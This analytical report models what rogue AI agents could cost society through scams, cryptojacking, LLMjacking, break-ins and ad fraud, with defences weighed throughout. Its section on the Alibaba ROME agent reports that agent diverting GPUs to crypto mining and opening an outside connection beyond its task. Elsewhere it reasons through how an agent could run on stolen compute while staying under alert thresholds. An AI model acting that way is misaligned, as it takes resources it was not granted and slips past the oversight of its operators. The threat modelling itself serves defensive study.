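There is less evidence on whether an AI can keep up a relationship long enough to exploit it. Gressel and colleagues had 22 volunteers chat on WhatsApp for a week with a human and an AI agent, without telling them that one partner was an AI. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded 46% of them (about ten people) and the human 18% (about four). The volunteers also reported more trust in the AI and sent it most of their messages.

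The human partners were university staff with six hours of training, not practised scammers. The human and AI partners also recommended different apps, and the volunteers had agreed to chat for at least 15 minutes a day, which a stranger on the internet would not have done. Installing an app is also a much smaller step than sending someone your savings. Still, the agent kept its cover for a week using models from 2024 and early 2025, and an apology was enough when it forgot a volunteer's name.

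Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* that AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm at getting people to donate real money to Save the Children. They did not test fraud. In their other experiments, AI changed people's political opinions more than any group of humans did, including champion debaters who had prepared for hours and stood to win cash prizes.

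The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it writes. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching.

An agent posing as a lonely stranger would have the same handicap. Gressel and colleagues built one that wrote 10 to 30 words at a time, added typos and waited minutes before answering. An agent posing as an investment adviser or a help desk might keep more of its advantage, since people expect long, quick answers from them. But an agent that only matched trained debaters would still be more than persuasive enough for a scam that breaks even at a few dollars.

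All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 onwards described using AI every day in the compounds, mainly to translate, polish and draft replies. None described a scam that AI ran from start to finish. The syndicates left the final stage to their most skilled people, because a mistake there could waste weeks of work. That reason carries less weight if an agent can do those weeks of work for a few dollars, because it could then fail in most of its attempts without losing much money.

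### The FBI's first count

In its report for 2025, the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) began tagging complaints that involve AI. According to PPC Land, it tagged 22,364 complaints with losses of $893 million, about 4% of all reported losses. The table compares these losses with the totals for each crime, which come from the IC3 and SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026).

| Type of crime | Reported losses, 2025 | Losses tagged as AI | Share |
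|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | $8,648 million | $632 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | $3,046 million | $30 million | 1.0% |
| Fake technical support | $2,100 million | $19 million | 0.9% |
| Romance and confidence scams | $929 million | $19 million | 2.0% |
| All complaints | $20,877 million | $893 million | 4.3% |

The count probably understates how often scammers use AI. The IC3 tags a complaint only if the victim mentions AI, and a victim fooled by a chatbot usually has no reason to mention it. The romance figure looks especially low compared with Gressel and colleagues' interviews, in which every insider asked about AI said the compounds used it.

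Some errors inflate the $893 million figure. A victim may wrongly suspect AI, or may mention it because the scammer was selling a fake "AI trading" product. More importantly, the figure covers every loss in which AI played any part, and human gangs might have stolen most of that money without it. The tagged complaints averaged about $40,000, twice the average for all complaints. That could mean AI makes scams more lucrative, or only that people who lose a lot of money write more detailed complaints.

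The figure is even less informative about rogue AI, because the IC3 does not record whether a human was directing the AI, and victims could rarely tell.

### Getting paid

Payment was the weak point of the spam trade. *Click Trajectories* (Levchenko et al., 2011) found that a few banks processed the card payments for nearly all the spam-advertised goods in the study. A spammer can replace a blocked website in minutes, but finding another bank takes much longer.

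Theft from bank accounts is also limited by the difficulty of getting the money out. Herley counts a stolen password as a failed attack if the thief cannot move the money out irreversibly. Doing so usually takes money mules, people who pass stolen money through their own accounts. An agent could recruit mules by chat, but they take a cut and might keep all the money. Banks can also stop a transfer if they hear of it in time. According to PPC Land, an FBI team working with banks tried to stop $1.16 billion in thefts in 2025 and froze 58% of it, although its 3,900 cases were a tiny fraction of the million complaints that year.

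Cryptocurrency removes much of this obstacle. An agent can create a wallet without a bank account, and nobody can easily reverse a payment to it. Human gangs eventually want ordinary money, but an agent that only needs computing power can pay hosting companies that accept cryptocurrency and may never have to cash out. Victims already pay this way, and complaints involving cryptocurrency accounted for $11.4 billion of the losses reported in 2025, more than half the total.

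The victim still has to buy the cryptocurrency, usually with money from a bank, and both the bank and the exchange can delay or question the purchase. In 2025, an FBI operation against cryptocurrency investment scams warned 3,780 victims, 78% of whom did not know they were being scammed. The bureau estimates that these warnings, which required no arrests, saved the victims $226 million.

This remaining obstacle protects people from small losses more than from large ones. Someone might pay $20 by card without much thought, but few people would open an account at a cryptocurrency exchange to pay it. An agent that takes only cryptocurrency may therefore have trouble collecting $5 from a victim. It could ask for gift cards instead, but would then have to find someone to buy them. The cheapest scams in the break-even table probably depend on ordinary payment channels, where banks and card companies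 can still block them.

### Filters

A filter on the victim's side works the same way whatever currency the scammer takes, but results so far vary widely. When Czybik and colleagues ran 3,949 of their emails through the university's commercial filter, it flagged one. Heiding and colleagues instead asked a language model to judge each email, and it caught 97.25% of the phishing emails without flagging any legitimate ones. However, the test set described in the preprint, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), contained 363 phishing emails and only 18 legitimate ones. A filter that wrongly flagged one legitimate email in 20 would still have had a 40% chance of flagging none of those 18.

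Even a filter that good would only raise the cost of delivering a scam email. If it stops 97.25% of emails, the sender needs about 36 for each one that gets through, so at three cents an email, each delivery costs about $1.10. That is a serious expense for an agent trying to take $5 from each victim, but it is trivial if the agent is after $5,000.

Friendly conversation is harder to filter. Gressel and colleagues ran 250 simulated romance-baiting dialogues through moderation tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI, and none of the tools correctly identified any of them. But Meta's tool flagged 98% of simulated tax scams, which are full of threats and demands. The romance dialogues covered only the weeks before anyone mentions money, when each message looks harmless on its own. Gressel and colleagues therefore recommend software that tracks the whole conversation and looks for signs such as sudden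 intimacy followed by investment advice. This software would have to run on the victim's phone or messaging service, because a rogue AI with its own open-weight model can avoid any filter that an AI company applies to its customers.

Herley suggests wasting scammers' time with decoys, people who reply but will never pay. This works well against human scammers, who lose hours to every false lead. Making an agent's scam unprofitable would take far more decoys. If 1% of real people would pay $1,500 and each conversation costs the agent five cents, it would take about 299 decoys for every real person. Defenders could run the decoys on AI too, but each conversation would cost them about as much as it costs the agent.

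### A limited supply of victims

Victims run out of money whichever currency they pay in, although scammers do come back for whatever is left. An IC3 notice describes recovery scams, in which criminals pose as FBI staff or others who can get the lost money back. Americans reported losing $1.4 billion to recovery scams in 2025.

Rogue agents would also compete with human gangs and with each other. Herley argues that criminals have only partial information about who pays because rivals do not share what they know. Copies of one agent might share it, which would make the population better at choosing victims than the same number of separate scammers. But they would still target the same people, so each success would leave fewer potential victims for the rest.

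Competition would lower the agents' profits long before it stopped the harm. New scams are worth starting until the share of people who would pay falls to the break-even point. With $1,500 to gain from each victim, a human operation spending $15 per conversation breaks even when one person in 100 pays, while an agent spending five cents breaks even at one in 30,000. If each of those 30,000 conversations takes one minute of somebody's time, the total is 500 hours, worth $12,500 at the $25 an hour used in the spam estimates, or more than eight times what the victim loses. People would probably stop answering strangers well before that point, which would protect them from scams but also leave honest strangers without replies.

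## Theft of computing power

An agent that steals computing power does not have to persuade anyone to pay it. It can turn that power into money, as human criminals do, or use it to run itself. Computing is a rogue AI's main running cost, so running on stolen computing power reduces the amount of money it needs to earn.

### Cryptojacking

Cryptojacking means mining cryptocurrency on other people's machines without permission. Mining earns newly issued coins in return for large amounts of computation. The thief keeps the coins, and the owner pays for the electricity or the rented server.

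Theft of computing power is common but affects a small share of machines. According to Kaspersky's *IT threat evolution in Q2 2026. Non-mobile statistics*, cryptocurrency miners attacked 213,003 users of the company's antivirus software that quarter, about three times as many as ransomware did. Kaspersky's *IT threat evolution in Q3 2025. Non-mobile statistics* gives a count of more than 254,000. Miners attacked 1.56% of users in Mali, the highest share in the company's country ranking. Kaspersky ICS CERT's *Threat landscape for industrial automation systems Q3 2025* (2025) gives a figure of 0.57% for industrial computers. All these figures count attacks that the software caught, so they reveal little about unprotected machines.

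The loss on a single computer is small. Assuming that mining makes a desktop draw an extra 100 watts around the clock and that electricity costs $0.20 per kilowatt-hour, the owner pays about $14 more a month. Businesses can lose more. Trend Micro's *Navigating the Landscape of Cloud-Based Cryptocurrency Mining* notes that a miner can overload a web server, which causes downtime and drives customers away.

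Some mining software comes inside other products. *Your Space is My Zone* (2026) identified 43 AI apps with mining code, 42 of them on Hugging Face and one on Replicate, another company that hosts models. The Replicate app offered to enlarge images, and anyone who paid to run it there also paid for the mining.

### Cloud accounts

Losses are much larger in the cloud, because an intruder can start new machines at the account holder's expense. FedScoop reports that someone guessed the password of an administrator account at USAID, the American foreign aid agency, and mined cryptocurrency on the agency's Microsoft cloud service. The charges came to about half a million dollars, and Microsoft alerted the agency. Microsoft describes attacks that cost the targeted organisations more than $300,000 in computing fees. Large cases attract the most attention, so a typical bill is probably much smaller.

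Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* (2026) describes intruders installing cryptocurrency miners within about 48 hours of a software flaw becoming public. An earlier Google analysis, covered in IT Pro's *Compromised Google Cloud Platform instances are riddled with cryptominers*, found that intruders used most of the hijacked machines for mining.

Other thieves open accounts in false names. Singapore Police Force's *Mined Over Matter* (2024) describes how Ho Jun Jia impersonated Marc Merrill, a co-founder of Riot Games, and obtained US$5.4 million of cloud services from Amazon and Google. He started in November 2017, and Amazon suspended the account in January 2018 after failing to collect a payment. Charles Parks continued for longer, taking more than $3.5 million of computing power from two providers between January and August 2021, according to *Crypto Influencer Sentenced to Prison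 for Multi-Million Dollar “Cryptojacking” Scheme*, a press release from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of New York.

### What a dollar of mining costs the victim

The best-known estimate is that victims pay $53 for every dollar a miner makes. *The Real Cost of Cryptomining* (Lang, 2022) explains how Sysdig, a company that sells cloud security, derived it. Sysdig's researchers found ten cryptocurrency wallets belonging to TeamTNT, a criminal group that hijacked cloud machines. The wallets had received about 40 Monero coins, worth about $8,100 in April 2022. The researchers then measured the cost of mining one coin on machines rented from Amazon and multiplied the median, about $11,000, by the number of coins. This gave a modelled cost of $430,000 rather than a sum of actual bills.

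The ratio of 53 is the $11,000 cost of mining a coin divided by the coin's price, a little over $200, so it doesn't depend on how many coins were mined. Infosecurity Magazine's *Crypto-Thieves Cost Victims 53 Times What They Make* points out that Sysdig may have missed some wallets, but finding them would raise both the victims' costs and the thieves' earnings and leave the ratio unchanged. The price of Monero matters much more, since at twice the price and the same mining cost, the ratio would have been about 26.

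The estimate also assumes that victims paid extra for every hour of mining. This is true if the thief starts new machines. But a server rented by the hour usually costs the same however heavily it is used, so mining on one that was already running may add nothing to the bill.

The two court cases provide independent figures, and they are much lower.

| Case | Computing power taken | Value of coins | Ratio |
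|---|---|---|---|
| TeamTNT, Sysdig's model | $430,000 | $8,100 | 53 |
| Parks | Over $3.5 million | Nearly $1 million | About 3.5 |
| Ho, counting only the coins he sold | S$7.5 million | S$350,000 | 21 |
| Ho, counting all the coins he mined | S$7.5 million | S$2.5 million | 3 |

Ho mined 1,468 coins of the cryptocurrency Ether but sold only 203. The last row values all 1,468 at the average price he got for the coins he sold, which makes the comparison with Parks fairer.

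Parks and Ho could choose their machines, while TeamTNT used whatever it found. Lang notes that mining on GPUs pays better but that most cloud machines have none. Parks and Ho both mined Ether, which suited GPUs but has been impossible to mine since its design changed in September 2022, so the low ratios may be out of date. A range of 3 to 50 is reasonable for mining, with the upper end more likely for ordinary servers. All these figures value computing power at the price customers pay, which is more than it costs the provider.

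### Stolen access to AI models

Criminals also steal access to paid AI models, a crime known as LLMjacking. They usually do it with a stolen API key, a string of characters that lets a program use a model at the key owner's expense.

Attempts to steal computing power are frequent. Techzine's *First large-scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks* reports that decoy systems recorded 35,000 attack sessions between December 2025 and January 2026, or 972 a day. Nobody knows how many attempts on real systems succeed, but the bills can be large. *LLMjacking* (David, 2026) cites Google research that found victims with more than $100,000 in fraudulent charges in a single day, and some with $1 million in total before the access ended. TechRadar's *LLM services are being hit by hackers* gave an earlier estimate of up to $46,000 a day.

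In March 2026, thieves stole an API key from the evaluation group METR and used about $600,000 worth of credits. Nobody noticed for weeks (Woollacott, 2026, *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys*), perhaps partly because METR was not paying for the credits. In November, hackers stole AI keys from customers of the hosting company Railway and ran up $740,000 in charges (eSecurity Planet, 2026, *Railway Breach Leads to $740,000 in Fraudulent AI Charges*).

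Thieves can resell the access. David describes a service called Jet Night, which offers unlimited use for about $60 a month and which Google believes runs on stolen keys. If a customer used $600 of inference a month (an invented figure), the ratio of the victim's cost to the seller's revenue would be 10. Business Standard (2026) also describes "cost harvesting", in which attackers use a company's AI access just to raise its bill. These attackers earn nothing from the models, so the ratio has no upper limit.

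A stolen API key gives a rogue AI access to a stronger model than it could run itself, and the AI needs no GPU to use it. But the model's provider can cancel the key at any time, so a population that relied on stolen keys would need a steady supply of new ones.

### Running on stolen computing power

The ratio of the victim's loss to the thief's gain should be much lower when the thief uses the computing power directly instead of mining cryptocurrency with it. If an agent runs on a stolen server that it would otherwise have rented for $1,000, it gains $1,000 and the victim loses $1,000 plus the cost of cleaning up, so the ratio is only slightly above 1.

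The system cited by Qu and colleagues costs $168 a week to run. If it ran on stolen machines, the victims would lose about that much. If it mined cryptocurrency on stolen machines to pay for rented ones, they would lose about $590 a week at Parks's ratio and $8,900 at Sysdig's. A population that can run directly on stolen machines therefore does far less damage per instance than one that uses them to mine cryptocurrency.

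No one has measured the ratio for inference, but it could be well above 1 for two reasons. First, an agent that pays nothing for computing power has little reason to save it. It might use $1,000 worth to do work that a cheaper model could have done for $100, which would make the ratio 10. Second, many stolen machines have no GPU and too little memory to run a useful model, so mining may be the only way to make money from them.

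Stolen computing power also has to count as revenue in the formula C = Σ Rᵢ × eᵢ, even though the agent never receives any money. Otherwise a population that stole all its computing power and earned nothing would appear to cost nothing.

### The mining incident at Alibaba

An AI agent may already have mined cryptocurrency without anyone asking it to. *Let It Flow* (2025), a paper from a team linked to the Chinese company Alibaba, describes an agent the team built, called ROME. Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged traffic from the team's training servers, including attempts to reach internal systems and patterns typical of mining. The team first suspected a configuration error or an outside intruder, but the alerts recurred over several runs and coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code.

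The team reports that the agent diverted GPUs from training to mining and, in one case, opened a remote connection to an outside address. Neither action was part of the agent's tasks or needed to complete them. The team says the mining raised operating costs but does not give a figure.

Commenters on a post on the forum LessWrong, *The first confirmed instance of an LLM going rogue*, quote a later, much milder statement attributed to the team. It says that a model investigating unusual processor use on a server decided to "simulate a cryptocurrency miner", and that this happened in an isolated sandbox and affected nothing outside. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's description of repeated violations "outside the bounds of the intended sandbox", though the statement may cover only one episode. One commenter also argued from the paper's structure that the activity may have come from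 another model, which was producing training data for ROME.

The LessWrong post says the agent had concluded that money would help it with its task, but the paper only calls the mining an "instrumental side effect" of training, which could mean a deliberate plan or a by-product. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) brought the case to wider attention. The agent was not rogue in the sense used here, because its developers could switch off the servers it ran on. The incident is some evidence that training can lead an agent to mine unprompted, but it provides no evidence that an agent can fund its own operation with the proceeds.

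### One hijacked account

Suppose an intruder uses a hijacked cloud account to run 100 data-centre GPUs for ten days. Rental prices vary with the chip and the provider, so take $3 per GPU per hour as an assumption. The bill is

100 × 24 × 10 × $3 = $72,000

Using 100 GPUs for 10 days would cost $48,000 at $2 per GPU-hour and $144,000 at $6. At $3, the USAID charges of half a million dollars would pay for the same number of GPUs for about 69 days.

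A miner would make about $1,400 from the $72,000 worth of computing power at Sysdig's ratio, or $21,000 at Parks's. A rogue AI could instead use it to run 100 instances for the ten days, if each needs one GPU. It could also steal much less, because a single GPU may be enough to keep an agent running, while a miner earns so little from each machine that it has to take many. One GPU costs $72 a day, or about $2,200 a month, which is less than half a percent of a $500,000 monthly cloud bill.

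### Who absorbs the bill

When a thief opens an account in a false name, the provider usually bears the loss because it has no real customer to charge. The Star's *S'porean jailed for using identities of two* (2022) reports that Merrill lost nothing because the services refunded the charges to his card.

When an intruder hijacks a customer's account, the customer is normally liable, because cloud contracts make customers responsible for their own passwords and keys. Providers often waive some or all of the charges, but mostly as a favour. It is less clear who should pay when the customer was not careless. In the Railway case, the attackers got in through a previously unknown flaw in Railway's own systems, according to TechRadar's *Cloud hosting firm Railway says recent breach leads to $740,000*. The customers, Railway and the AI companies could each argue that one of the others should pay.

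### Caps, alerts and identity checks

The simplest defence is a spending cap. A cap of $5,000 a day would have cut the victim's loss on a $100,000 day by 95%. But reaching a hard cap also cuts off the company's own service, so companies have a reason to set it high or go without one. Hatagale, of the security firm SecureLayer7, recommends combining caps with alerts for AI use that does not match the company's own traffic.

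Alerts work best against large thefts. An alert that catches a hundred new GPUs may miss one extra GPU in a large account. An agent that stays below the alert threshold could go unnoticed for months, but the threshold also limits how much it can take. Alerts may therefore do more to keep the theft small than to end it. Monitoring network traffic can help, as it did at Alibaba, when the theft doesn't show up on the bill.

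Identity checks make it harder to open accounts in false names, but both court cases show that a plausible story can get around them. Parks told one provider that he was building a training company for 10,000 students. Ho persuaded Amazon to continue its service after he left a US$1.8 million bill unpaid. An AI agent could write such emails for a few cents, so checks that rely on correspondence will probably get weaker. Checking identity documents or requiring payment in advance should work better. Neither measure helps when an intruder takes over the account of a customer who has already met these requirements.

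### Home devices

None of these defences covers a TV box in somebody's living room, which has no usage bill, no security staff and no provider checking who uses it. Attacks on such devices are constant. Kaspersky's decoys still receive mostly variants of Mirai, a family of botnet software that infects cameras, routers and similar devices. MSP Channel's *SonicWall reveals 2026 Cyber Protect Report* cites 610 million attacks on connected devices, up 11%, as counted by SonicWall, which sells firewalls. One device can receive thousands of automated attacks, so that number does not show how many devices attackers control.

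Each device provides very little computing power. Anthropic's researchers needed 15 TV boxes to run one small model slowly. If running part of a model draws an extra 5 watts, at $0.20 per kilowatt-hour each owner pays about 72 cents more a month, or about $130 a year for all 15 owners together. Even an owner who found out might do nothing, because a new box costs $55, about as much as six years of the stolen electricity.

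## Break-ins and the standing cost of defence

A company or public agency has more to lose from an intruder than the owner of a TV box does, and it pays for defence even when nobody gets in. Software constantly scans the internet for weak points. Most scans lead to nothing, but some come just before an attack, so defenders can't ignore them.

Monitoring tools flag suspicious activity, and staff have to decide which alerts matter, a job called triage. When a serious flaw in widely used software becomes known, staff drop other work to install the fix, and they may take a service offline until it is installed. After a successful break-in, the organisation also loses business during the downtime and has to rebuild machines and notify everyone whose data leaked.

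### Readiness and incidents

Some of these costs arise only when there is an incident, and others arise every year regardless. The table uses invented figures for a well-defended company that pays $60 an hour for security work.

| Cost | Assumption | Yearly cost | If attempts double |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readiness | Staff, monitoring and backups | $300,000 | $300,000 |
| Triage | 2,000 alerts, 15 minutes each | $30,000 | $60,000 |
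| Emergency patching | 4 patches, 100 hours each | $24,000 | $24,000 |
| Break-ins | 5% chance of losing $1 million | $50,000 | $100,000 |
| Total | | $404,000 | $484,000 |

Doubling the number of break-in attempts raises the company's total costs by only 20%, because it would need most of its defences anyway. Spending on emergency patching stays the same because it depends on how many flaws are discovered. A small rogue AI population would therefore add little to this company's costs, unless it had to hire another analyst to handle the extra alerts.

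Incidents probably cost businesses as a whole more than readiness does, about twice as much on GovAI's central estimates. An increase in attempts would hurt companies that spend little on readiness much more than it would hurt the company in the table.

### The PHP emergency

In October 2026 many organisations had to defend against a wave of attacks that never came. On 21 October PHP's developers released emergency fixes for two critical flaws in the programming language, which an estimated 70% of websites use. According to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches...* (2026), security researchers had found the flaws in audits using OpenAI and Google models. Word leaked early, and many people feared that attackers using AI would exploit the flaws before they were fixed. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) reports that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily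 limited access to their sites.

Five days after the release, attackers had broken into a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) found no reports of mass exploitation. The quick response may be partly why.

Nobody has published a total cost. If a million organisations each spent two hours on the problem at $60 an hour, the labour alone would come to $120 million. Only part of that sum is due to the fear of fast attackers, because the organisations would have had to install the fixes eventually. The same fear also accounts for the cost of restricting the sites. A flaw this widespread also exposes insurers to many claims at once.

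### The attacks of autumn 2026

By then, attackers were using AI agents on a large scale. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) described the change in November in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*. Since September, the NCSC had observed "a marked rise" in attacks using "agentic offensive frameworks" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). These are programs meant for security testing that let an AI model run hacking tools by itself. Attackers combined them with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. Some attacks caused downtime, and others gave the attackers a foothold for later use (Faisal, 2026, *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks*).

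None of the weaknesses were new, and the NCSC thinks good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it saw. But good practice is a yearly expense that many organisations have avoided. In *Cyber chief*, the NCSC blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations exposed. The agency can judge only the attacks it knows about. Current frameworks are noisy and easy to detect, but the NCSC warned that future ones might be stealthier.

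The best numbers come from Japan, where companies must report leaks of personal data within three to five days of discovering them. The country's privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, published preliminary counts in *最近の不正アクセスによる個人データの漏えい等の傾向* (2026). The table adds up the commission's monthly figures.

| People affected | Reports, April to September | Reports, 1–16 October |
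|---|---|---|
| Up to 100,000 | 1,093 | 588 |
| 100,000 to 1 million | 39 | 23 |
| 1 million to 10 million | 17 | 18 |
| Over 10 million | 2 | 4 |
| Unknown | 113 | 197 |
| All | 1,264 | 830 |

The 830 reports in 16 days come to about 52 a day, five times September's rate. Those 16 days also had more leaks affecting over a million people than the previous six months. There were 1,256 reports in the whole previous fiscal year, according to Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026).

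The number of break-ins in Japan may have risen less than the number of reports. A company and the contractor handling its data may both report the same leak, and Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) notes that one attack on a cloud provider can affect many companies. *Estimating the Social Cost of Corporate Data Breaches* (Alkarmi, Sarabi and Liu, 2026) removed 46,207 of the 84,631 reports in an American database as duplicates. However, the Japanese counts leave out finance and telecommunications, which would raise the total.

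It is uncertain how much of the increase is due to AI. Nippon.com says many of the breaches probably involved AI, while ScanNetSecurity's *今後も同種のサイバー攻撃続く恐れ 標的調査や侵害にAI使用の可能性* (2026) reports that Japan's National Cybersecurity Office described AI use as a possibility.

The FBI warned on 5 December of "largely automated cyberattacks" on government, police and other critical organisations since at least October. Its announcement, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), gives no count of incidents. "Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI. Skinner (2026), in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, reports that the US cybersecurity agency CISA had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools.

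The FBI's warning creates work for defenders. Constantin (2026), in *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'*, reports that the FBI linked 102 internet addresses to attacks. The bureau advises organisations to investigate an address before blocking it, because a harmless service may now be using it. Attackers may also label their traffic "authorized" or "security-scan", so staff have to work out which scans their own company ordered.

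### Attacks without an operator

ThreatRoundup's *FBI: AI Attack Kits Are Hitting Governments* (2026) points out that people still chose the targets and supervised the runs in these attacks. A rogue AI would have to do both itself, and also turn its access into money or computing power. The Japanese surge therefore can't be scaled up or down to estimate what a rogue population would do.

Rogue agents would probably also have different aims from today's attackers. Earlier in 2026, Britain was dealing with four nationally significant incidents a week, and officials traced most of them to hostile governments, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency handling four major incidents a week* (2026). Rogue agents that need servers and money would have little use for state secrets. They would also gain more from keeping a hijacked server running than from shutting it down, so they might cause less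 downtime per break-in than a ransomware gang does.

The costs of triage and patching carry over more directly to rogue AIs, because defenders usually cannot tell whether a person is supervising a scan. The attacks would also remain cheap and persistent, because an agent can keep trying every known weakness on every machine without an operator.

The spread of ARTEX, the framework at the centre of the FBI's warning, also suggests that such software is hard to withdraw. Its developers released it as open source in July, and attackers were using it by August. It disappeared from the code-sharing site GitHub on 8 October. According to ThreatRoundup, 8,427 ARTEX control panels were exposed on the internet between June and late November, and 7,596 of them first appeared after the takedown. Some belonged to researchers and legitimate testers, but removing the original copy clearly did not stop people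 from installing the software, and a rogue AI built on an open-weight model would have the same advantage.

### What one break-in costs

Most break-ins cause small losses, but a few cause enormous ones. The law firm Slaughter and May (2025) cites an estimate that the ransomware attack on the retailer Marks and Spencer cost more than £300 million. If 999 other companies each lost £10,000 (an invented figure), the average loss across all 1,000 would be about £310,000, or 31 times what nearly all of them lost. The average cost per incident is therefore useful for calculating a national total, but not for estimating what a typical victim loses.

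The Japanese reports are similarly skewed. Of the 1,784 with a known number of people affected, 94% involved 100,000 people or fewer. The 41 largest account for at least 95 million of the 260 million people affected, counting each at the bottom of its size band. These figures count people, not money, and a leak of ten million email addresses may do less harm than a leak of a thousand people's medical records.

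The skew makes any yearly cost estimate for a rogue population unreliable. A million break-ins at $10,000 each would cost $10 billion, about as much as the NotPetya outbreak of 2017. The total would depend heavily on whether agents sometimes caused an accident that large, and a few years without one would be weak evidence that the risk was low.

### What a stolen record costs the person it describes

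A company's own losses also don't include the harm to people whose data it lost. Alkarmi and colleagues tried to estimate how much those people lose through identity theft, in which criminals misuse their accounts or open new ones in their names.

They pooled answers from 41,091 identity theft victims in six American surveys from 2008 to 2021. For each victim, they added up the money lost, the value of the time spent dealing with the theft, and the medical costs of the resulting distress. They then compared the number of victims over time with the dates of very large breaches. The rise in identity theft after these breaches was statistically significant once they allowed one to two months for victims to notice. They used that rise to estimate how many exposed records lead to a theft, and multiplied the resulting number of victims by the cost per victim.

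Their lower bound counts only the short-term rise after a breach, while the upper bound adds a long-term effect that fades over the years. They applied the method to three breaches and compared the results with what the companies paid in settlements.

| Breach | Lower bound compared with settlement |
|---|---|
| Heartland Payment Systems, 2009 | 5 times as large |
| Target, 2013 | 16 times as large |
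| Equifax, 2017 | 0.4 times as large ($263.8 million against a cap of $700 million) |

The upper bound for Equifax is $1.72 billion, about two and a half times the cap, so it is unclear whether the settlement covered the harm. In the other two cases, victims bore most of the cost even on the cautious estimate.

Alkarmi and colleagues see evidence that each further stolen record does less damage because criminals already have so many. This is plausible, because someone whose details are already on sale loses less when another company leaks them. In Japan, 260 million personal records leaked in about half a year, roughly two for each inhabitant.

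But three breaches are weak evidence for it. The ratio rose between Heartland and Target before it fell, and a larger settlement narrows the gap even if the damage stays the same. The average cost per victim has also fallen since 2016, but Alkarmi and colleagues think this is probably because of chip cards and better fraud detection. The surveys also have gaps, and filling them with a smooth curve makes it harder to see how a breach affected thefts.

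If saturation is real, a rogue population that steals more and more data would do less harm per record to the people the data belongs to. Companies' costs would not fall in the same way, because they would still have to investigate each breach and notify everyone affected. The decline in harm per record might also partly reverse if criminals leave records unused because they lack the time to exploit them. An agent that can hold a conversation for five cents could work through old stolen lists that no human gang would bother with.

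### AI on the defenders' side

Defenders also have AI, which is good at finding flaws, as the PHP audits showed. In *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, the UK AI Security Institute describes work with the NCSC on using AI to strengthen systems and detect threats.

AI can also prove that certain flaws are absent. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude wrote proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. A computer can check these proofs step by step. For some libraries, Claude first had to fix bugs it had found. Such work used to be very slow. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years.

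Each proof covers only the property it states. One shows that single-threaded test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. It does not protect against a stolen password or a server left open, and the NCSC warns that attackers can now find a forgotten key in minutes. Proofs will therefore help most with widely used code, where a single flaw could expose millions of machines.

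Attackers may gain more than defenders in the short term. Martin reports that David Chismon of the NCSC warned that defensive agents are not yet mature enough to rely on, and the agency argues in *One does not simply defend agentically* that defenders cannot use AI in the same way as attackers. This is likely because mistakes do more harm in defence. An attacking agent that makes a wrong move can usually try again, but a defending agent that wrongly shuts down a payroll server has caused the damage it was supposed to prevent. The FBI recommends automatic containment, which carries this risk, and having a person approve payments, which slows down ordinary business.

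A fix also helps only if someone installs it. Large cloud companies can update their servers in hours, but a small firm may have no one to do it, and the maker of an old camera may have stopped issuing updates.

### A population that does not improve

Suppose that rogue agents never get any better at breaking in, while defences do. If the agents can break into V₀ machines today, owners fix a share p of the fixable ones each year, and U machines never get fixed, the number still open after t years is

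V(t) = U + (V₀ − U)(1 − p)ᵗ

If 100,000 machines are open today, 10,000 of them are never fixed (U), and 20% of the remaining fixable machines are fixed each year (p), about 39,500 are still open after five years and 19,700 after ten. These inputs are assumptions, but for any p above zero the number falls fastest at first and then levels off at U. The AI population would increasingly run on neglected devices and in small organisations, where infections can last for years.

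Break-ins would become rarer for everyone who kept their defences up to date, but those defences would still cost about as much. A company that stopped patching because attacks had declined would soon be vulnerable again. For well-run organisations, the yearly cost would then be almost entirely defence.

Assuming that the agents' ability stays fixed is optimistic, because a rogue AI could download a newer open-weight model whenever one came out. New software and devices also bring new flaws, which would raise V even if the agents stayed the same. Defenders would then have to improve faster to keep the number of open machines from growing.

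## Automated traffic and advertising fraud

A neglected camera or TV box is too weak to run a useful AI model by itself, but it can load web pages, and its requests look like those of an ordinary household. Rogue agents could use such devices to fake an audience and charge advertisers for it. This traffic would add to the large share of web requests that software already sends.

### Counting bots

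Bot traffic consists of requests that software sends to websites and apps without a person operating it. It includes requests from search engine crawlers, which copy pages for an index, and from programs that try stolen passwords.

Most published figures come from companies that sit between websites and their visitors. Some bots identify themselves in a label sent with each request, and the company can check the label against the operator's known internet addresses or a cryptographic signature. To catch the others, the company's software looks for signs such as inhuman speed or abnormal browser behaviour. Labels alone are unreliable. In Thales' *Bad Bot Report* (2026), 41% of malicious bot traffic was labelled as coming from the Chrome browser. HUMAN Security's *The 2026 State of AI Traffic & Cyberthreat Benchmark Report* (2026) reports that many requests labelled as coming from ChatGPT,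 Mistral or Perplexity came from somewhere else.

Bots that pass every check count as human. These would probably include most rogue agents that ran their own models and sent their requests through hijacked home devices.

### Whether bots are half of all traffic

| Source | What it counts | Period | Bot share |
|---|---|---|---|
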